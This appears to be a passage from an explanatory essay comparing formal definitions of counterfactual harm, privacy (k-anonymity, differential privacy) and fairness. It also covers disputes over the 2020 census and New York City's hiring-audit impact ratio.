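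The main example in *Counterfactual harm* involves two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered untreated. Treatment 2 also saves 40% of patients and treatment 1 saves 30%, so each has a net gain of 30 percentage points.

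Richens and colleagues proved that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the two treatments. To make it prefer treatment 1, they have it maximise U − λh instead, where h is harm and λ is the agent's aversion to harm.

Their central theorem concerns agents that maximise the average of a score based only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, as standard machine learning systems do. An action is needlessly harmful if another available action would do at least as well on average with less harm. The theorem assumes that the person cares about outcomes, not just about which action the agent takes. It shows that for any such score, there is a change in the environment after which maximising the score can lead to a needlessly harmful action, even if the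 agent retrains.

The proof uses the fact that the same success rates are compatible with different amounts of harm. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients if the allergy is equally common among those who would have recovered untreated and those who would have died. It would harm nobody if only patients who would have died had the allergy, and 20% if only patients who would have recovered had it. The recovery rate is 80% in all three cases. The proof constructs two environments with identical success rates. One action does more harm than another in the first environment and less in the second, but the score ranks them the same way in both, so its ranking is wrong in one of them.

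The theorem proves that such a change exists but doesn't show that it is likely. It is also a problem for the harm formula, because an agent that uses the formula can't tell the two environments apart by experiment either. The agent avoids the mistake only if somebody gives it the correct causal model.

Richens and colleagues also applied the formula to the antipsychotic aripiprazole, using a model, based on trial results, of how symptoms respond to the dose. The dose with the greatest average improvement was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. They found that a lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90% while reducing the average improvement by only 2%. Harm here means worse symptoms than with no drug, so side effects don't count. The calculation also assumes that a patient's response follows the same parameters at every dose, which no trial can check because a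 patient can't take two different doses at the same time.

### Comparing with a default utility

Beckers and colleagues think the comparative account fails because it uses too simple an idea of causation. It considers only whether the outcome would have been different without the act, which lawyers call but-for causation. Under their own definition, an action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

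1. The outcome is worse for the person than a default utility d, which is roughly what the person could reasonably expect.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

For "strict" harm, they add that the alternative must not in fact have led to something even worse.

The second condition uses a definition of actual causation that lets the analyst hold some facts fixed while changing others. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we remove the heart attack but hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and if the default is being alive, it harmed him.

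This definition of causation had already needed repairs. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published the first version in 2001. It let the analyst set other variables to values they never had, within limits, and in 2003 Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case where this gave the wrong answer. In their example, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B fires it, or if C shoots him. A loads the gun, B doesn't fire, and C shoots. The 2001 definition makes A's loading the gun a cause of death, because it would have affected whether the prisoner died if B had fired and C had not. Halpern and Pearl tightened the limits in 2005. After further counterexamples, Halpern simplified the definition in 2015, so that the analyst may hold other variables only at their actual values. Since B didn't fire and C did, loading the gun makes no difference to whether the prisoner dies, and so it is not a cause. Beckers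 and colleagues use the 2015 version.

The default utility can vary with custom. A waiter in the United States can expect a tip, so a customer who leaves none harms him, while in much of Europe the same customer only fails to benefit him. Beckers and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage and use it to analyse disputes. Suppose a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a worse collision with a stationary car, slightly injuring its passenger, Bob. If the car's only options were to swerve or do nothing, it harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him. Bob says that he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that option, and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The definition identifies what the two sides disagree about, though it doesn't settle who is right.

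### The same cases under both definitions

Each team published cases against the other. The table compares the two definitions on several cases, including ones from before the dispute.

| Case | Default action | Default utility |
|---|---|---|
| A heart attack kills Batman just before a cannonball would have | Harm only if the analyst ignores the path through the cannonball | Harm |
| Batman keeps his golf clubs | No harm if the default is keeping them | No harm if the default is having no clubs |
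| A doctor follows the guidelines, and the drug causes a rare, severe reaction | No harm compared with the guidelines; harm compared with no treatment | Harm |
| An officer doesn't try to rescue a soldier who would have died anyway | No harm | Harm |
| Alice keeps a golf club that would have deterred Bob's robber | No harm | Harm |
| A thief takes $100 from Bob, and a friend replaces it | Harm, if the analyst ignores the friend's response | No harm if the default is what Bob had before |

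Beckers and colleagues use the drug case to argue that, under Richens and colleagues' definition, a default action can never count as harmful, however bad its outcome. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, not a standard of good conduct, so the analyst can compare the drug with no treatment. That answers the objection, but the analyst still has to know that no treatment is the right comparison here, and that the guidelines are the right one when a doctor neglects a patient.

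The last three cases come from Richens and colleagues. In the soldier's case, he is drowning while two enemy snipers watch. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sniper didn't fire and imagine a rescue, neither sniper fires and the soldier lives, so the officer's decision counts as a cause of the death and as a harm. The same reasoning gave the right answer for Batman. Richens and colleagues conclude that causing a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient.

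The definition also fails in the robbery case, because it assigns one default utility to the whole situation and the default therefore cannot be higher for the robber than for Alice. The robber harmed Bob, so the default must be higher than Bob's utility when he is robbed. But Alice could have prevented the robbery with a gift she didn't owe Bob, so by the same default she harmed him too.

Each definition gives the expected verdict in most of these cases if the analyst chooses a suitable default. This is weak evidence for either definition, because the analyst can adjust the default, the paths or the variables until it gives that verdict.

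### Putting a number on harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, extend their definition to amounts. If the action caused outcome o rather than a better outcome o′, the harm is

max(0, min(d, U(o′)) − U(o)),

and the analyst uses the alternative that makes this largest. In an expanded version of 2026, they apply it to the two treatments, with recovery as the default. Treatment 2 now harms 20% of patients, because it causes every death that follows it, including the deaths of people whom the disease would have killed. Treatment 1 harms 16%. It leaves 20% of patients to die, and treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of them.

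Richens and colleagues argue that this misuses the word "harm". They say doctors usually judge a drug's harm against no treatment or a placebo, and a drug is less beneficial, not harmful, if it helps some patients less than another drug would. Beckers and colleagues answer that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, and so would be preferable to one that uses treatment 2. Under Beckers and colleagues' own method, treating nobody would harm 46% of patients, because half would die and 92% of those would have survived with at least one of the treatments.

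Their objection applies fully to someone who only minimises harm, whereas Richens and colleagues weigh harm against utility. On their measure, giving no treatment scores 0.5 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, where λ is the weight on harm, so leaving everyone untreated is better only if λ is above 3. Richens and colleagues used values of 10 and 100 in their aripiprazole experiment. At either value, their agent would leave patients untreated for a disease that kills half of them rather than use a treatment after which 80% recover.

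The choice of default utility can also determine which treatment a patient gets. Suppose a drug keeps a patient stable (utility 0.5), while surgery restores full health (utility 1) but has a 2% risk of death (utility 0). If the default is full health, the expected harm is 0.5 for the drug and 0.02 for surgery, so surgery is better. If the patient is used to the drug and the default is 0.5, the drug does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.01, so the drug is better.

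Beckers and colleagues go further in fitting the measure to people's reactions. In one example, driving at the speed limit carries a one in a million risk of a fatal accident per trip, and driving at 80% of the limit halves it. Minimising expected harm favours the slower speed, but most people prefer the faster one. The proposed remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero. That may be how drivers think, but it is a doubtful rule for a car manufacturer, because over a billion trips the faster speed would cause about 500 more fatal accidents. Beckers and colleagues themselves say policymakers will have to weigh how people do react against how they should.

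Richens and colleagues also argue that the rival definition is intractable in large models. The analyst may have to try every combination of an alternative action and a set of facts to hold fixed, and the number of such sets doubles with each extra variable. Beckers and colleagues proved that deciding whether harm occurred is DP-complete, so it is at least as hard as NP-complete problems and probably takes exponential time in the worst case. Exhaustive search is impossible even in the aripiprazole model, because the dose can take infinitely many values.

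Beckers and colleagues expect most practical models to be small, and symmetries to help with the large ones. They add that but-for causation often suffices and is much faster to check. But using it in place of actual causation gives up one of their main improvements on Richens and colleagues' definition.

### The objection from medical statistics

Several statisticians reject counterfactual harm altogether as a guide to treatment. They mainly criticized a proposal by Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl that doctors consider how many patients a treatment benefits and how many it harms, as well as the difference between the two.

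Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, give the example of a disease from which 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without it. The treatment may harm nobody, if 21% would recover either way and another 28% recover only because of it. Or it may harm 21%, if everyone who would recover untreated fails to recover with treatment, while a different 49% benefit. Even a perfect trial cannot distinguish between these possibilities, or any in between, because no patient can be both treated and untreated. The trial determines the amount of harm only in special cases, such as when nobody recovers untreated.

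Dawid and Senn also argue on ethical grounds that always choosing the option with the higher recovery rate maximises the number of recoveries, so any rule that decides differently must lose some of them. Suppose a rule counts each harm three times as heavily as each benefit. If the treatment harms 21% of patients and benefits 49%, the doctor withholds it, because 0.49 is less than 3 × 0.21 = 0.63. Out of 1,000 patients, 210 then recover instead of 490.

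In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) argue from medical ethics that "do no harm" can't mean avoiding all counterfactual harm. When two treatments do equally well in trials, a doctor who uses either has provided due care, even though some patients would have done better on the other one. The paper describes an alternative, interventionist harm, which occurs when a patient's expected result, given what the doctor can know about the patient, is worse than it would be under the other option.

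Mueller and Pearl address the problem of measurement by combining trials with records of what happens when patients choose for themselves. Suppose half of the patients would choose the treatment. In that half, 70% recover with it and none without it, while in the other half 28% recover with it and 42% without it. Across all patients, the recovery rates are still 49% with treatment and 21% without, but the treatment must now harm at least 7% of all patients, because it lowers recovery in the second half by 14 points. However, a doctor who knows these rates can ask patients what they would choose and treat only the first half, so that 56% of all patients recover. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that doctors can use a patient's intention in this way as ordinary medical information, without counterfactuals.

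Mueller and Pearl objected that a rational decision-maker can't ignore counterfactuals entirely. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud reworked their examples and showed more generally that both approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. Disagreement remains when someone gives harm more weight than an equal benefit.

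Richens and colleagues partly address cases where the causal model is unknown by assuming the largest harm that the data allow. For a yes-or-no outcome, the share of patients harmed cannot exceed either the recovery rate under the default or the death rate under the treatment. In their example, these rates are 50% and 20% for both treatments, so the cautious estimate is 20% for each and no longer shows the difference that motivated the definition.

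The objection is strongest when recovery rates are the only evidence, but doctors sometimes have more. An autopsy might show that an allergic reaction killed a patient, which would help establish how many people treatment 2 kills, though not how many of them would otherwise have lived. The ethical argument is also limited because treatments 1 and 2 have the same recovery rate, so just as many patients recover if a doctor prefers the one that kills nobody.

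### Three treatments and a circle

Most of this debate was about comparing one treatment with one alternative. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) constructed an example with three options for latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease.

| Option | Results after a year |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 have extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 recover with side effects |
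| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 have multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/6 recover without side effects |

From worst to best, the outcomes are death, extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, latent tuberculosis, recovery with side effects and recovery without side effects. At least half of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever benefit is at least as likely as harm will therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But at least two thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics, so by the same rule the doctor's final choice is worse than the original one.

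This refutes a rule that counts only how many patients do better or worse and takes each new treatment as the next baseline. Richens and colleagues' formula accounts for the size of each loss and keeps one default, so it gives every option a single score and can't rank the options in a cycle. But it also gives an odd result here. If the six outcomes have utilities from 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5, so any aversion to harm makes the agent stay with whichever option was the default.

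Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utilities, which always gives a consistent order, but that order depends on the utilities chosen. One reasonable-looking set ranks strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and another reverses the ranking. The debate continued in 2026 with *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, which cites work from both sides.

### Inferring an AI's view of harm from its behaviour

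Recent AI safety research has applied these ideas to a system's own beliefs about harm. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can learn about such beliefs from the system's behaviour. They assume that the system acts on an internal causal model and correctly predicts the results of its decisions in the environment where people observe it.

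In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Two internal models fit everything an observer has seen, including how often each treatment works and how it relates to blood pressure. The observer wants to know which treatment the AI would choose if another drug held patients' blood pressure at one level. Under the first model, the treatments would have average scores of 0.2 and 0.8, so the AI would choose the second. Under the other model, the scores would be 0.8 and 0.4, so it would choose the first.

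Bellot and colleagues proved that an observer can't determine from behaviour alone how harmful an AI believes its decisions to be, because harm depends on what would have happened to the same person under a different decision. Two systems could therefore behave identically in every test even if one expects its decisions to harm more people than the other does.

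## A comparison from data privacy: k-anonymity and differential privacy

Data privacy researchers have also tried to turn an informal idea into a formula. Counterexamples undermined k-anonymity, a popular definition, within a few years. Differential privacy followed in 2006 and has lasted much better.

Both definitions address how a hospital or census office can publish useful data without exposing the people in it. Deleting names isn't enough. In the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency shared medical records of about 135,000 state employees and their relatives, believing the data to be anonymous. Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, describes buying the Cambridge voter list for twenty dollars. William Weld, then the state's governor, lived in Cambridge. Six people on the list had his date of birth, three of them were men, and he was the only one of the three in his ZIP code. His date of birth, sex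 and ZIP code were enough to find his medical records.

### Hiding each person in a group

*Protecting Privacy when Disclosing Information* (Samarati and Sweeney, 1998) proposed a definition meant to block this kind of matching. A quasi-identifier is a set of attributes, such as birth date, sex and ZIP code, that somebody could look up in outside records. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k rows. To achieve this, the data holder replaces exact values with broader ones or leaves out unusual rows. Anyone who compares the table with a voter list then finds at least k possible rows for each person.

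Sweeney illustrates the definition with an eleven-row table in which k is 2. Here are five of the rows:

| Race | Born | Sex | ZIP code | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1964 | Male | 0213* | Chest pain |
| White | 1964 | Male | 0213* | Obesity |
| White | 1964 | Male | 0213* | Shortness of breath |
| White | 1967 | Male | 0213* | Chest pain |
| White | 1967 | Male | 0213* | Chest pain |

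Every combination of the first four columns appears at least twice, so these rows are 2-anonymous. But a neighbour who knows that a white man born in 1967 is in the table can learn that he had chest pain without knowing which row is his, because both matching rows list it. Elsewhere in the full table, two black women born in 1965 both have hypertension. The definition puts no condition on the last column, so it doesn't prevent such disclosures.

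Sweeney wrote in 2002 that k-anonymity protects against direct matching with known sources, but that other inferences may remain possible. Samarati and Sweeney had assumed that the data holder can tell which attributes outsiders might match, though they admitted that no data holder always knows what the recipients know. The definition did what they claimed, but most patients would take privacy to mean more than hiding which row is theirs.

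### Two repairs

Machanavajjhala, Gehrke and colleagues (2006), in *l-Diversity*, aimed to protect the diagnosis as well. They called the problem in the table the homogeneity attack, and noted that other researchers had discussed it as early as 1999. They also estimated how often it would arise. Suppose a table covers 60,000 people in groups of five, and three diagnoses are equally common and unrelated to the quasi-identifier. All five people in a group share a diagnosis with probability 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81. About 148 of the 12,000 groups would therefore reveal their members' diagnoses, exposing about 740 people.

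An outsider can also infer a person's diagnosis from a group with mixed diagnoses. In another example from Machanavajjhala and colleagues, a woman knows that her friend belongs to a group whose members have either heart disease or a viral infection. She believes that heart disease is very rare among people of her friend's background, so she concludes that her friend has the infection.

Their definition, ℓ-diversity, requires at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute in every group. The simplest version just counts different values. A stricter one uses entropy, which is highest when all the values are equally common. If p(s) is the share of a group with the value s, each group must satisfy

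−Σ p(s) log p(s) ≥ log ℓ.

A year later, *t-Closeness* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007) gave counterexamples to this as well. Suppose 10,000 people take a test for a virus and 1% are positive. A group with equal numbers of positive and negative results is as diverse as two values allow, but it raises each member's apparent chance of infection from 1% to 50%. A group with 49 positive results and 1 negative has the same entropy as a group with 1 positive and 49 negative, although the privacy risks are very different. The values in a group can also have different names but similar meanings. If the members of a group have a gastric ulcer, gastritis or stomach cancer, the group contains three diagnoses but still reveals that every member has a stomach disease.

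Li and colleagues therefore required the distribution of sensitive values in each group to be within a distance t of the distribution in the whole table. They measured distance as the smallest average shift in values that would turn one distribution into the other. For example, a table might list nine people earning 3,000, 4,000 and so on up to 11,000. To match the whole table, a group earning 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 would have to shift its values by 3,000 on average, and a group earning 6,000, 8,000 and 11,000 by about 1,300. Setting t to 2,000 would reject only the first group.

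This repair makes the table less useful to medical researchers, who often want to know how illness varies with age or place. The more each group resembles the whole table, the less the table shows about that variation. Li and colleagues accept the loss because the same link between personal details and illness also exposes people.

### Tables that are safe only separately

Sweeney had also described a problem that neither repair solves. For example, a hospital publishes two 2-anonymous tables made from the same records, and only one patient has hypertension. One table lists this patient as a woman born in 1965 and hides her race and the last digit of her ZIP code. The other hides her sex and exact age but lists her as white and living in 02139. Anyone who joins the tables on the diagnosis learns that the patient is a white woman who was born in 1965 and lives in 02139, and no other patient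 fits that description. Sweeney proposed basing every later table on the earlier one, or treating every published column as part of the quasi-identifier.

That works only if one organisation controls all the tables. Suppose a woman has the same illness on record at a hospital and at a clinic that don't coordinate. Half of her group in the hospital's table have diabetes and half have flu, while her group in the clinic's table is evenly split between diabetes and asthma. Both tables can be 2-anonymous and 2-diverse. They can even satisfy t-closeness with t = 0, if every group in a table has the same mix. Yet anyone who can find her group in both tables can work out that she has diabetes.

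### Differential privacy

*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) put a condition on the procedure that produces an answer instead of on the published table. It continued research that Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim had begun in 2003 with a general attack that can reconstruct most of a database's contents if the database answers enough questions with too little random error.

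Let M be a procedure that uses some randomness to turn a dataset into a published answer. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible answers,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

When ε is small, the answer is almost equally likely whatever that one record contains.

Randomised response, a survey method from the 1960s, is a simple example. Each person secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they answer a sensitive question truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes says "yes" with probability 0.75, and someone whose true answer is no does so with probability 0.25. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

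The survey is still useful because the researcher knows the coins' probabilities and can use them to estimate how many people have a true answer of yes. If 300 of 1,000 people do, the expected number who say "yes" is 0.75 × 300 + 0.25 × 700 = 400. From that 40%, the researcher can calculate the true share: (0.40 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.30. Chance typically moves this estimate by two or three percentage points.

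The definition covers an adversary with any background knowledge, including every other record in the dataset, so nobody has to guess which attributes outsiders can look up. One person's answer can change the odds of any belief about that person by a factor of at most e^ε. In the survey, if the chance that someone's true answer is "yes" is 1%, seeing them answer "yes" raises it to about 3%. In the virus example, the 2-diverse group raised the corresponding chance to 50%.

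An organisation that already holds everybody's data can add the noise itself. One person changes a count by at most 1, so random noise with an average size of 1/ε, drawn from a suitable distribution, is enough to satisfy the definition.

Proofs of two further properties came with the definition or soon after it. One concerns combining several releases. Suppose the survey asks the same question twice, with new coin flips each time. A person whose true answer is yes says "yes" both times with probability 9/16, and a person whose true answer is no does so with probability 1/16. The ratio rises from 3 to 9, so ε doubles. In general, the values of ε add up. Each release still reduces privacy, but the data holder can calculate the maximum total loss in advance and stop at a limit. If the hospital and the clinic had each published differentially private statistics, the patient's total exposure would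 have been at most the sum of their two ε values, even though neither knew about the other.

The other property is that later processing can't increase ε. Let g be any calculation on the published answer, such as comparing it with a voter list. The result of g falls in a set S exactly when the published answer is in the set of answers that g sends to S. The definition covers every set of published answers, so the same bound applies to the result of g. Someone would have to go back to the confidential data to learn more about a person than ε allows.

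### Correlated records and the choice of ε

In 2011 Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala, who had helped develop ℓ-diversity, pointed out that differential privacy can protect people less than they expect when records depend on one another. Suppose Bob lives in a household of ten, and a disease is so contagious that either all ten have it or none do. A health office publishes the number of cases in the household with ε = 0.5, so the published number is off by 2 on average. A published number of 10 is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely if everyone is infected as if no one is. An observer who had thought both cases equally likely would now be more than 99% sure that Bob is ill.

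The procedure still satisfies the definition. If Bob had withheld his record, the true count would have been 9 and the observer would have reached almost the same conclusion. Defenders can say that differential privacy limits what people reveal by taking part, not what others can work out about them from their relatives' data. That position is consistent, but Bob may have expected more protection. A health office that foresees the problem can make ε ten times smaller, but this raises the average error from 2 to 20 and makes the count useless for a household of ten. Kifer and Machanavajjhala proved more generally that no definition can guarantee both privacy and useful answers without assumptions about how the data arose.

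The definition also doesn't set a value for ε. A company can truthfully call a product differentially private with ε = 10, although its output could then multiply the odds that a suspicion about someone is true by up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. That is enough to raise a 1% suspicion to more than 99%. A small ε can also be misleading if it applies to each record rather than each person. If a hospital protects each visit with ε = 0.5, a patient with 20 visits has a total ε of 10.

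In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues. In its announcement, NIST called differential privacy relatively mature but said that a lack of standards makes it harder to use well. It gave the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will ever be able to re-identify a person in the database. The definition of differential privacy does not support that promise at any useful value of ε.

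### The dispute over the census

The largest public argument about differential privacy is over the 2020 US census, where the Census Bureau added noise to its published figures. The noise matters most in small places. An average error of 2 people is negligible for a city of 100,000, but it is 10% of the population of a block with 20 residents.

NIST and the Census Bureau both belong to the Department of Commerce. Fifteen months after the NIST guidelines, the department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned "noise infusion" from all statistics that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. The ban also covers record swapping and synthetic data, but it applies only to new products. The preferred method is now coarsening (rounding or grouping figures), and the agencies may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding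 the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the order responds to concerns that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. The Census Bureau plans to release a trial dataset in mid-2027 to inform its methods for 2030.

Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, objects that coarsened totals can still expose individual businesses when somebody combines them. Dwork helped to invent differential privacy and isn't a neutral party, but anyone can check the arithmetic. In an example adapted from hers, a county has two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. The Bureau publishes only totals that cover two companies each:

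| Total | Employees |
|---|---|
| Both companies in North Bend | 42 |
| Both companies in South Bend | 58 |
| Both breweries | 80 |
| Both bottlers | 20 |
| Both publicly owned companies | 38 |

The North Bend and publicly owned totals add up to 80, which counts the North Bend brewery's employees twice and each bottler's employees once. Subtracting the 20 bottling employees leaves 60, so the brewery has 30 employees, and the other three numbers follow. This is the same failure as with Sweeney's two hospital tables.

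Johnson and Bowen write in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves protection closer to the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau had shown to be insufficient by simulating attacks.

Differential privacy makes no promise about accuracy, so none of this is a counterexample to it. The dispute is about how much accuracy to give up, and partly about whether to protect the information at all. According to Dwork, the Center for Renewing America, a think tank that campaigned against differential privacy, complained that the method would prevent anyone from using the census to establish an individual's citizenship. Dwork replies that federal law requires the Bureau to conceal such facts. In its explainer on the order, the Data Foundation warns that a policy choice can be hidden in technical work. The choice of ε is a good example because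 it looks technical but determines how much accuracy everyone loses to protect each person.

### How far the comparison goes

Researchers can check whether any definition still holds when two things that satisfy it separately are combined. Demographic parity can fail this check, for example when an employer uses two tests that each pass half the men and half the women. If the same men pass both tests but no woman does, an employer who requires both hires half the men and no women. Low impact has a similar weakness. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that several low-impact AIs could have a large impact together.

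This comparison does not establish that differential privacy has lasted because of its proof about combined releases, since it covers only one pair of definitions, and they differ in several other ways. Dwork and colleagues could build on a known attack. They also promised something narrower than many people mean by privacy, as the example of Bob's household shows, which made the promise easier to keep. The k-anonymity guarantee was narrow too, but people wanted it to hide diagnoses as well as identities.

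Privacy may also be easier to formalise than fairness or harm. The probabilities in the formula for differential privacy come from randomness that the data holder introduces, so the data holder can calculate them exactly. A court applying one threshold to everybody needs defendants' true risks, which nobody observes, and a doctor measuring counterfactual harm needs to know how the same patient would have done on another treatment. A proof about combination would not provide either piece of information.

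## How the definitions spread, and when their flaws were found

Dwork and colleagues designed differential privacy after other researchers had published an attack that it would have to withstand. Researchers proposed most of the other definitions without a published attack to test them against. The table shows when someone first published a flaw or limit of each definition and how far it had spread by then.

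| Definition | First stated | First flaws or limits in print | Adoption by then | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, in the loose form of the four-fifths rule | 1978 | 2012 at the latest, by Dwork and colleagues | US hiring guideline | New methods for achieving it in 2013 and 2015; New York City rule in 2023 |
| Calibration | 1971 or earlier | 1971, by Darlington (conflict with a relative of equalised odds) | Educational testing | Defence of COMPAS in 2016 |
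| Equalised odds | October 2016 | September 2016, by Kleinberg and colleagues; October 2016, by its authors | None | Standard metric in software |
| Counterfactual fairness | 2017 | 2017, by its authors (untestable assumptions); 2022, by outsiders (lotteries) | None in 2017; a research literature by 2022 | Still in use in 2026 |
| Utility indifference | 2010 | 2010, by its author; 2015, by him and three others (the coin) | A few researchers | Several replacement formulas |
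| Off-switch game | 2016 | 2016, by its authors (human error); 2017, by Carey (programming errors) | None in 2016 | A textbook and a popular book |
| Relative reachability and attainable utility | 2018 | 2018 and 2019, by their authors and colleagues in the field | Small experiments | Parts reused in later systems |
| Two formal definitions of harm | 2022 | 2022, by each team against the other | None | Debate continuing in 2026 |
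| k-anonymity | 1998 | 1999, by other researchers (identical diagnoses) | Little | Wide use, then repairs in 2006 and 2007 |
| Differential privacy | 2006 | 2011, by Kifer and Machanavajjhala (related records) | Research | 2020 US census; 2026 ban on added noise in new Commerce Department statistics |
| Median impact ratio for hiring software | December 2022 | January 2023, by an auditing company | Draft rule | Final rule in April 2023 |

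Counterfactual fairness comes closest to having been adopted before it was tested. It already had a research literature of its own when, five years after it was defined, researchers proved that it can force a college to admit people by lottery. Differential privacy also spread through research for five years before anyone published the problem of related records, but that problem limits the scope of its guarantee without making the guarantee false.

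More often, the flaw was in print before most people adopted the definition. k-anonymity became popular after researchers had pointed out that everyone in a group might share a diagnosis. Computer scientists kept producing methods for demographic parity after 2012. The conflict between fairness criteria had been in the psychological literature for 45 years when the COMPAS dispute began. The people who adopted these definitions may or may not have known about the flaws.

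The premise does not hold at all for corrigibility and low impact. The researchers who proposed these definitions published the failures themselves, and hardly anyone outside a small research field was using the formulas. The off-switch game is a mixed case, because some popular accounts left out assumptions that the original paper stated.

Every definition in the table has a published flaw, so these cases can't show how often people adopt a definition that turns out to be sound. They also provide no evidence about definitions that nobody has checked for flaws.

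### A ratio becomes law in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-documented case of adoption into law. The city council passed it in November 2021. Employers that use certain software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), no other jurisdiction had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

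Laws on AI audits rarely contain a formula. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare seven sets of audit requirements, one of them only a proposal. Most of the others call for risk or impact assessments. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for example, uses a questionnaire with 51 questions about risk and 34 about reducing it. New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144, instead told auditors exactly what to calculate. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the impact ratio of a group as

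impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

Auditors must calculate such ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The formula comes from the same federal guidelines as the four-fifths rule, but the city left out the rule's threshold of 0.8.

The final rule includes an example audit of software that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. Local Law 144 would require an employer with that result to publish it, but would not stop the employer from using the software. The law relies on applicants to avoid such employers, and on publicity to make employers and vendors improve their tools.

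The department published its first draft, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), on 23 September 2022. The same day, Fred Oswald of Rice University posted a comment on the department's page for the draft, pointing out faults in the four-fifths rule. If an employer selects 2% of one group and 1.5% of another, he wrote, the ratio is 0.75 and breaks the rule, although the rates differ by only half a percentage point. If the employer selects 95% and 76%, the ratio is 0.8 and passes, yet the second group's rejection rate is 24%, almost five times the first group's 5%. The rule gives different answers depending on whether someone compares selection rates or rejection rates.

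### From the average to the median

Some hiring software gives each applicant a score and leaves the employer to choose a cut-off. The department therefore needed a version of the impact ratio for scores. Its *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022) proposed dividing a group's average score by that of the highest-scoring group.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, explain this as an analogy with the rule for selections. A selection rate is also an average, with each selected person counted as 1 and each rejected person as 0. The analogy fails because groups with equal averages have identical results when those are the only two values, but can have very different results when scores range from 0 to 100.

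Another defect of the ratio of averages is that a vendor could raise it without changing the ranking, by adding the same number of points to everybody's score. If two groups average 40 and 50, the ratio is 0.8. Adding 50 points to every score raises it to 90/100, or 0.9.

In December 2022 the department replaced the average with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. The impact ratio is now a group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. Adding points to every score no longer changes anything, but a new problem appears. Suppose ten people from each of two groups apply:

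| | Lower five scores | Upper five scores | Average | Share above the overall median of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 45 each | 55 each | 50 | 50% |
| Group B | 20 each | 80 each | 50 | 50% |

Both the draft measure and its replacement give each group an impact ratio of 1. But if an employer interviews only the five best applicants, nobody from group A gets an interview. Rejecting only the five worst excludes half of group B and nobody from group A. The software favours one group or the other depending on the cut-off, except at the median, where the groups fare equally.

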